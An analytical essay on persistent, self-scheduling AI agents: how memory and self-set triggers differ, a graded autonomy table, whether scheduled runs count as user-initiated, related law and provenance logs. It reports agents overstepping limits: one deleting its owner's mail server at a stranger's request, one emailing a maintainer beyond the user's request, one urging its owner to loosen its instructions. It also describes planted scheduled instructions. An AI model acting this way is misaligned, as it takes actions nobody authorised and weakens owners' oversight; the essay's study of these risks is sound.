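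Brady argues against building long-lived agents as "stateless tools that happen to persist". In his 23-day deployment, an agent named Curragh repeatedly had trouble delegating programming tasks to a helper agent. It stored a lesson about giving tighter instructions, then retrieved and applied it the next time. On another day, Curragh referred to a conversation from that morning in a web interface when it answered the operator's email. In both cases, earlier sessions changed what the agent did later. The evidence comes from one agent and was reported by its builder, so it shows that such continuity is possible but not how reliable it is.

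However, persistence alone does not make a system an agent. A backup program has a stored goal, a record of past runs and a schedule that outlasts every login, and it is still a tool in the ordinary sense. If persistence were enough, the scheduled script from the release watch would also qualify as an agent. An agent can also act in the way Karnofsky worried about without persisting, for example by deleting a database in a single two-minute session.

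### Separating memory from waking

A chatbot that remembers its users but has no scheduler tests both views. It keeps goals and facts across sessions but does nothing until somebody writes to it. In tests by Xu and colleagues, planted scheduled entries fired more often than planted memories, which had to wait for a suitable request. This suggests that scheduling makes an essential difference, since otherwise planted instructions should be about as dangerous in the chatbot as in an agent with a schedule.

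That counts against the view that nothing changes, but it doesn't make the chatbot a persistent agent, because the user can stop it by not using it, and a stored memory the user has forgotten about costs nothing while the chatbot is not in use.

Suppose a system schedules its own runs but keeps no memory between them. Every ten minutes it receives the same fixed prompt, reads the release page and schedules another run. After version 5.0 appeared, it would send the same message every ten minutes indefinitely, because it would have no record of the earlier ones. This could be expensive and annoying, but the system couldn't build on earlier work or carry out a plan over several days unless it found traces of its earlier actions in the outside world, such as a copy of its message in the user's mailbox.

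This memoryless system is harder to build than it seems, because a trigger is itself stored state. If the agent writes the prompt for its next run, it can include notes such as "37 checks done, page down since 15:10, user not yet told". It can therefore pass information between runs even after a deployer switches off its memory. To prevent this, the runtime has to use a fixed prompt and let the agent choose only the time of the next run.

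Memory lets an agent build on its earlier runs, and self-scheduling lets the next run start without a person. An agent with both can pursue a goal over weeks with nobody present, which would be difficult with only one of them.

### How often agents schedule themselves unprompted

An agent that can pursue a goal over many runs may still not do so. Shapira and colleagues gave heartbeats and cron jobs to six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. An agent setting up an email account, for example, could have written the remaining steps into HEARTBEAT.md and worked through them at successive wake-ups, but the agents very rarely did anything like this. They asked their owners for detailed instructions instead, and one agent, Ash, did so even after being told to act autonomously. The researchers found that making an agent work on its own was more like traditional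 programming than people might expect, except that they wrote the instructions in ordinary language instead of code.

The scheduler was faulty for part of the study. Scheduled tasks often failed to fire, and some agents had no working cron jobs for the first few days. Agents can't easily build on earlier runs that never happened, so their early failure to do so could have come from the models or from the scheduler. On 10 February 2026 the researchers upgraded to a version that fixed some of the faults, but still did not see agents pursue goals this way without explicit instructions. The later observations are better evidence, but they cover only the rest of a two-week study with two models.

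Shapira and colleagues place their agents at L2 on a published scale of autonomy that runs from L0 to L5. An L2 agent can carry out a well-defined part of a task by itself. An L3 agent would also recognise when a situation was beyond its competence and hand control to a person. By this measure, the agents lacked both the initiative to continue and the judgement to know when to stop. An agent could develop one before the other, and it would be more dangerous to leave with a scheduler if it developed initiative first.

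The finding concerns goals that agents pursue without instruction. It doesn't show that agents hesitate to schedule when a request seems to call for it. In the looping test, an instruction to keep answering another agent was enough for Flux to create a cron job with no end date.

Curragh could also schedule its own work. Brady's list of notable behaviours includes bug reports that Curragh wrote about its own infrastructure, but no case in which it scheduled a project nobody had requested. This adds only a little to the evidence, because the list covers only highlights.

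Neither study tested models released after early 2026. A newer model may behave differently, and so may the same model with different instructions. For example, Codex's unreleased Persistent mode and Letta Code both instruct the agent to arrange follow-up work. A developer can make a passive agent active by editing a prompt, so a deployer should repeat the measurement whenever the model or its standing instructions change.

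The tester counts the triggers that no request explains. If there are none in 300 independent runs, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent, because at a rate of 1 per cent there would be only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of seeing none. A rate just under 1 per cent would still allow about ten unrequested triggers in the release watcher's 1,008 runs. The tester therefore needs at least several hundred runs, including some with failures and unfinished work, since those give an agent the most reason to schedule something.

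### How users see an agent that wakes up by itself

Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether a system schedules itself. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions, using memory, scheduled wake-ups or tools. One participant, P10, had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without being asked. She knew how the wake-up worked but was still moved. She said "waking him up was programmed", but that the companion had decided at that moment what it wanted to do.

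In terms of the formula, P10 controlled the activation time and the model chose the action. She described the mechanism accurately. But she had set the timer herself, so her impression that the system was independent came from the model's choice of action, not from self-scheduling. An agent that quietly sets its own timer to repeat a routine check might not give that impression.

Seeing the companion as independent also affected how some participants configured it. P3 deleted much of her agent's system prompt, its standing instructions, at what she called the agent's "strong suggestion". P10 worked hard to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Other participants kept firm limits. P6 required confirmation before the agent spent money, and P1 restricted her agent to read-only access after it changed files on her computer. P3's case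 gives owners who limit self-scheduling a reason to be careful when the agent itself argues for looser limits.

The interviews contain little about unrequested messages, so the study's evidence on them comes mainly from the code of open-source agents. Unrequested messages from assistants had to be useful. One assistant, GAIA, contacts the user unprompted only about explicit reminders or tracked tasks. Companions also sent them for the sake of the relationship. A long silence can prompt the companion app Miru to send a greeting, and another, N.E.K.O, invites the user to play small games.

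Feng and colleagues suggest that declining a "thinking of you" message may feel more like rebuffing someone than switching off a feature. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the design rather than measuring it. The systems also handle refusals differently. N.E.K.O waits longer before its next invitation, while Miru records the user's response in its notes on the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows those notes to the user. From the conversation alone, a user can't tell whether an agent is silent because code prevents it from writing or because the model happened not to write.

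All ten participants were women from one social media platform, and nine described their companions as romantic partners. Their accounts show that people can understand the mechanism and still have an impression of independence, but an office worker might feel differently about a release watcher.

### A graded test

Brady proposes the label "Artificial Retainer" for a system with lasting memory, defined authority and a continuing relationship with one person, like a lawyer on retainer. Such a system also acts without waiting for instructions, can refuse some requests and records every decision. The label usefully describes what a well-run persistent agent might be, but it doesn't help classify a badly run one. An agent with years of memory but no usable logs would not qualify, and its owner would still need a way to classify it.

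Four questions give a more practical answer. Each has three levels, and a higher level means that the system depends less on a person.

| Question | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the next activation? | A person, each time | A fixed rule that a person set or approved | The agent |
| Who writes the goal? | A person | The agent, with a person's approval of the exact text | The agent, without approval |
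| What state persists? | Nothing the agent wrote | Set fields, such as a version number | Free text that later runs read |
| Does it end by default? | Yes, after each run | Yes, at a date or limit the agent can't change | No, it continues until someone or something stops it |

The levels are only a rough ordering, so adding them up would hide the differences that matter. The table below applies them to the release watch and the simpler systems discussed above.

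| System | Activation | Goal | State | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person pastes in their own notes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A chatbot with memory but no scheduler | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A self-waking agent with a fixed prompt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The release watch, ending on 16 November | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same watch without an expiry date | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A watch that sets its own pace, rewrites its prompt and renews itself | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

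The release watch with an expiry date keeps most of the features that made tools seem safe. It gathers data in one predetermined way, by reading a page, and sends the result to the user, who decides what to do. The only other thing it can do is delete its own job. Once the user has approved the schedule, it is therefore close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It also meets LessWrong's three conditions for a service: it produces one message, uses at most 1,008 runs costing about $81, and is limited to one week.

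Removing the expiry date changes one level, because it removes the bounds on resources and time. The watcher still only reads and reports, so Karnofsky's argument applies as before. But if the project changes its numbering and publishes the next version as "2027.1", a watcher that waits for the exact label "version 5.0" will never find it and will keep checking, at a cost of about $4,205 a year. It has become an open-ended process with a very modest goal. A deployer can restore the bounds without changing the model or the prompt, by adding an end date that the agent can't extend.

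The self-renewing watch has lost both safeguards. It keeps running by default, towards a goal whose current wording nobody has approved, and its later runs read whatever the earlier ones wrote. The deployer should treat it as a persistent agent and test it over weeks, because testing single sessions can't reveal an instruction that disappears after 100 rewrites. Locking the goal and the end date is the quickest way to lower its levels. The agent could still choose when to check next, with much less risk.

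The four questions measure how far a system can continue without a person, not how much harm it can do. If the owner lets the expiring release watch restart failed builds, it still scores 1 on all four, but it no longer leaves every decision to the user. An agent that runs once and can delete a production database scores 0 on all four, so its permissions need separate limits.

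## Deciding whether a self-scheduled run counts as started by a person

At 5:40 on Saturday, the release watcher fetches the project's page for the 700th time. The user, who asked for the watch on Monday, is asleep. Whether a person started this visit matters because some companies and many service terms treat visits requested by a user differently from automatic ones. Laws on automated decisions and contracts, and disputes about who is responsible for harm, depend on related questions that are easy to confuse with this one.

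### Websites and services that treat user requests differently

A website can use a file named robots.txt to ask automatic visitors to stay away from certain pages, but the file doesn't block them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, adopted the format as RFC 9309. As Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024) points out, the standard describes crawlers only as "automatic clients" and leaves readers to infer the rest from context. Most of that context concerns crawlers that burden a site by visiting every address on it.

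Google distinguishes crawlers, which automatically discover and scan websites, from fetchers, which typically make a single request on behalf of a user. Its common crawlers always obey robots.txt on automatic crawls. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore" the file because a user requested the fetch. The release watcher fits neither description well. It reads the same page every time instead of discovering new ones, but it makes 1,008 visits a week, far more than a fetcher's typical single request.

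Google's list of user-triggered fetchers includes Google-Agent, which browses the web and performs actions when a user asks, and Feedfetcher, which crawls news feeds for Google News. Because feeds announce updates, Feedfetcher presumably revisits them without a new request each time. Google therefore seems to accept some recurring visits as user-triggered, though its list includes no limit on how long after a request a visit still counts.

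When ChatGPT opens a page for a user, it can identify itself as ChatGPT-User. OpenAI writes that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these visits because users initiate them, and that ChatGPT-User doesn't crawl the web automatically. A scheduled check fits the first statement better than the second, and OpenAI's description doesn't mention scheduled tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI removed wording that had applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User as well as to its crawlers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

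Anthropic describes visits by its Claude-User fetcher as user-initiated but honours robots.txt for them anyway, so a site owner can block them along with the crawlers, whether or not a person started the run. Anthropic has separate guidance for the browsers it hosts for Claude, so the same rule may not cover them.

Cloudflare filters automatic visitors for many websites and sorts them by behaviour. Its *Verified bots* defines "Agent" as a user-directed visit on behalf of a human and gives feed readers and monitoring services their own categories. The release watcher could plausibly belong to all three. The choice matters because Cloudflare used to let every verified bot through automatically but now decides by category, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. Verified bots in every category must obey robots.txt, so the "Agent" label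 wouldn't exempt the watcher.

The proposed standard *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) describes a public card on which operators can state an automated visitor's name, purpose and expected request rate. An optional "trigger" field has two values: "fetcher", for requests a user initiated, and "crawler", for autonomous scanning. Neither fits a run that an agent scheduled for itself. The card also describes the agent as a whole, so a page the agent opens during a chat would carry the same label as the 700th scheduled check, unless the operator published two cards. The proposal is an early draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon and may change.

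Service terms often draw a similar line between a person using a service interactively and a program using it. Suppose a company hosts the project's build logs, lets members read them in a browser and charges separately for access by programs. The user's membership determines which logs the watcher may read, but not whether a program may read them 144 times a day. That depends on how the terms define programmatic use. Terms that define it by the type of connection treat a check at 5:40 the same as one at noon, and terms that require a person at the keyboard count neither as interactive. A deployer who is unsure should assume that a scheduled run is programmatic, because labelling it "user-requested" in a log doesn't change the contract.

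### Three tests

An origin test counts a run as started by a person if it traces back to a person's request. The best argument for this test is that the user caused the whole series of runs, just as people who set an alarm clock wake themselves even though they are asleep when it rings. A user who asks once for a week of checks on a web page also wants the same information as one who reloads the page by hand.

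The origin test is too lenient because almost every run passes it. A forgotten watch that renewed itself 61 times would still pass after a year, and so would a search engine's crawler, because an engineer once started it. Tracing a run to its origin can also lead to the wrong person. In Maloyan and Namiot's health-check example, the runtime treats the job as the owner's even though a stranger's email supplied the address.

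A proximate test counts a run as started by a person only if a person started it directly, for instance by sending a message. The test is easy to apply because the runtime can detect whether a person's input or a trigger started the run. It also separates scheduled runs from manual ones, which differ in the load they create. If 10,000 users each set up a release watch, the project's server receives 10,080,000 requests a week, or about 17 a second. If the same people checked by hand once a day, it would receive 70,000 a week.

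But under the proximate test, a reminder to check the page at 17:00 doesn't count as started by a person, even when the user chose both the task and the minute. A run that fetches 50,000 pages is much worse for a website, but it counts if the user started it directly by typing "Download every page on this site now".

A scope test counts a run as started by a person if its task and timing fall within what that person asked for. The 17:00 reminder passes, and a job that a stranger planted in a comment fails. The test is close to what people mean by "I asked it to do that". Its weakness is that somebody has to interpret the request. "Keep an eye on the release and deal with any problems" covers almost anything, while "Tell me when version 5.0 is out" gives neither an interval nor an end date. A website can't see the request, so it would have to rely on the interpretation of the operator, who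 usually gains from a broad one.

### Applying the tests to one chain

Suppose the user types "Tell me when version 5.0 is out" on Monday at 09:04. In this version of the watch, the agent can schedule runs and send email without approval. It reads the releases page and schedules a check every ten minutes.

On Thursday at 14:20, the agent runs a check and finds a notice that version 5.0 is late and that details will appear on the project's mailing list. It schedules a follow-up run for 16:05. In that run, the agent reads the mailing list, finds no details and emails one of the project's maintainers, a volunteer the user has never met, to ask for a release date.

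| Step | Origin test | Proximate test | Scope test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:04: the agent reads the page and schedules the checks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if ten-minute checks are a fair reading of the request |
| Thursday 14:20: a check reads the page and schedules a follow-up | Yes | No | Yes, because it is still looking for the release |
| Thursday 16:05: the follow-up reads the mailing list | Yes | No | Probably, though the user mentioned no other source |
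| Thursday 16:06: the same run emails the maintainer | Yes | No | No, because the user asked for news and not for contact with anyone else |

The origin test gives the same result at every step, so it can't distinguish the email from a page visit. The proximate test's result changes at the first scheduled check, although that check does exactly what the user wanted. Only the scope test's result changes at the email, the first step that takes up another person's time.

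The mailing-list visit and the email belong to one run, so a deployer has to apply the scope test to each action rather than to the whole run. The people Feng and colleagues interviewed made a similar division when they regarded their companion agent's wake-up as their own doing and its choice of action as the agent's. The verdict also depends heavily on how the user words the request. If the user had written "Find out when version 5.0 is due, and ask the maintainers if you need to", the email would have been within scope, even with the same triggers.

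A deployer can use different tests for different purposes. For visits to websites, the proximate test is the fairest, because the site's owner bears the load and can't see what the user asked for. The watcher should therefore treat its scheduled checks as automatic and obey robots.txt. If the file bars automatic visitors from the releases page, the watcher can't check it, although the user could still open the page by hand. The user might then ask the project for a feed or an email notice. A bulk download should obey the file too, even when a person has just requested it.

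The scope test is better for deciding what the agent may do without asking again. Under that test, the runtime would have held the email for the user's approval. The origin test is too permissive for either purpose, but it helps find a person who can explain the run or stop it.

### What the law turns on

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Whether it applies depends on whether a human took a real part in the decision, not on who started the process. Suppose an employer tells an agent to reject unsuitable job applications every night. The runs pass the origin and scope tests, but if nobody reviews the rejections, the decisions are still solely automated.

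Conversely, if the agent schedules a run that nobody requested but a manager carefully considers its recommendation, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Under European guidance, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, so approving every recommendation unread wouldn't be enough. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The release watcher doesn't make decisions about people, so it doesn't raise this issue.

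The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its design to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". That covers both a chatbot that waits for every message and an agent that starts its own runs, so a system can fall under the Act even if a person starts every run. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to monitor it, disregard its output and stop it.

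Knowing who started the run isn't enough to tell whether a system meets this duty. An employer might start the screening by hand every evening and have no way to interrupt it. A self-scheduled run could do better if it has a working stop control and somebody is watching, although it is harder to have somebody watching in the middle of the night.

American contract law addresses initiation more directly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program used "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to one, without a person's review. Such programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions at the time. According to the act's official comments, the program is a tool of the person who uses it, and that person is generally responsible for the results.

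Suppose the user has authorised the release watcher to buy the $200 licence, and it does so at 02:20 on Thursday. The user is unlikely to escape the contract just because they were asleep. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise protects contracts made through electronic agents, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it doesn't define when an action is attributable. That is fairly easy to decide when the user authorised the purchase, but much harder when a planted instruction caused it, and other rules, such as those on authority and mistake, may then decide the outcome. The drafters of the 1999 act expected that programs might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

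### Answering for a run that nobody started

In the licence example, the contract can bind the user even though no person started the run. It makes sense that a person can likewise be responsible for harm caused by such a run. Otherwise, an operator could avoid responsibility by having the agent schedule another run and do anything risky there.

Knowing who started a run doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that deleted its owner's mail server at another person's request, without the owner's knowledge. Although a person had clearly prompted the deletion, the researchers found it unclear whether the fault lay with that person, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers who had given the agent unrestricted command-line access, or the company whose model complied with the request. They use "responsibility" only for people and institutions,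 and add that it is even harder to trace when agents trigger one another's actions.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, is only partly helpful. Shapira and colleagues cite Kolt (2025), who points out that AI agents have wide discretion over open-ended tasks and often know things their principals don't, yet nothing holds them to a duty of loyalty as it would a human representative. An employee who wrote to the maintainer against instructions could face consequences, but when a software agent does the same, the consequences have to fall on the people who set it up.

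The user is the natural person to answer first for the email to the maintainer, because the user asked for the watch and gave the agent access to email. If the product switched that access on by default, its developer shares the responsibility. The developer's share is larger when no user asked for anything, as with ChatGPT's built-in finances update. If a stranger planted the instruction, the stranger is to blame, but the owner still has to stop the job and repair the damage. Shapira and colleagues recommend that builders and deployers at least state in advance what human oversight exists, what it can plausibly achieve and which failures remain.

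### What a log or request header should state

Applying these tests later requires a record of how each run came about. Three items would cover most needs: the person whose request began the lineage, the number of triggers the agent wrote between that request and the current run, and the time of the last human confirmation.

| Run | Originating person | Self-scheduled steps | Last human confirmation |
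|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:04, in the chat | The user | 0 | Monday 09:04 |
| Thursday 14:20, a regular check | The user | 1 | Monday 09:04 |
| Thursday 16:05, the follow-up | The user | 2 | Monday 09:04 |
| The same check a year later, if everyone has forgotten it | The user | 1 | A year ago |

As the last row shows, the record needs a date as well as a count because the count doesn't rise when everyone forgets a recurring job. The count is more useful for chains that grow quickly, since an agent can be 30 steps from its user within an hour. "Confirmation" should mean that a person approved this particular job. Opening the app doesn't qualify, and neither does an "always allow" setting from months ago. As with approval requests, the runtime, not the model, should fill in all three items.

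When Simon Willison inspected a request from ChatGPT's browsing agent in August 2025, he found a signed header that named chatgpt.com and was valid for one hour. The signature covered the website, the path and the type of request. A site could use the signature to confirm that the request came from OpenAI's service, but none of the signed fields identified a person or showed whether the run was scheduled.

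Since July 2026, Cloudflare has recorded whether a bot is controlled by one operator or can be directed by many end users. It calls the second kind an intermediary, and notes that a website may trust the company that runs such a service without trusting everyone who uses it. Cloudflare is experimenting with a header that passes on information about the end user, so that a site can apply its preferences to whoever is ultimately responsible. A similar header could carry a step count and a confirmation date. A site might then serve a scheduled check that a user confirmed yesterday and slow down one that nobody has confirmed since last year.

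Several other drafts would record more of the chain. *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026) proposes a header that would let a website check every delegation from the human to the current agent, with each granting no more authority than the one before. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want audit records to link what the user intended, what the agent was authorised to do and what it did. This work may eventually contribute to official standards. NIST, the US standards institute, announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, and Shapira and colleagues report that its priorities include agent identity and authorisation.

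*Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) has the most detailed design for a log. The log starts with a digitally signed record of the person, the request and its declared scope. Each agent that handles the task adds a signed entry with its interpretation of the task. Dalugoda compares the problem to an intern who goes out for a coffee and comes back with a pound of beans, although nobody along the way exceeded their authority.

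Dalugoda designed the protocol for agents that pass work to each other, but it would work just as well for one agent's successive runs. In the chain above, the entries might be "Tell me when version 5.0 is out", "Read the mailing list for details of the delay" and "Ask a maintainer for the date". An auditor could see where the task left its original scope and whether any run happened after the period the user had authorised.

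The record depends on honest summaries, and a valid signature doesn't show whether somebody has left off the last entry, which here would be the one about the email. Dalugoda allows a component outside the agent's control to write the entries, and a deployer should use one.

Dalugoda also forbids services from using the record to grant or refuse access, because a second access check alongside the normal one creates another point of attack. Cloudflare's experiment has the opposite aim of helping websites decide how to treat a request. The two are compatible if the full record stays in the operator's log and the website receives only a short statement. The site can use that statement to set a request rate and leave permissions to its normal login system.

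The short statement shouldn't contain the user's name. A fixed identifier in each of 1,008 visits would let the site track that user, and sites that shared data could track them across the web. A different random identifier for each site would still let a site block one badly behaved user, and the operator could look up the name if a complaint arrived. An email to a stranger needs plainer wording, such as "An automated agent sent this message for a user who has not read it", and an address that reaches a person.

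An operator could still write "0 steps" on every request, particularly if websites began to block higher numbers. A signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true. Websites can check the statement against behaviour to some extent, because visits exactly ten minutes apart, day and night, are unlikely to come from a person. Cloudflare's policy already forbids traffic that doesn't match a service's disclosed purpose, and Cloudflare removes services that break the policy from its list of verified bots.
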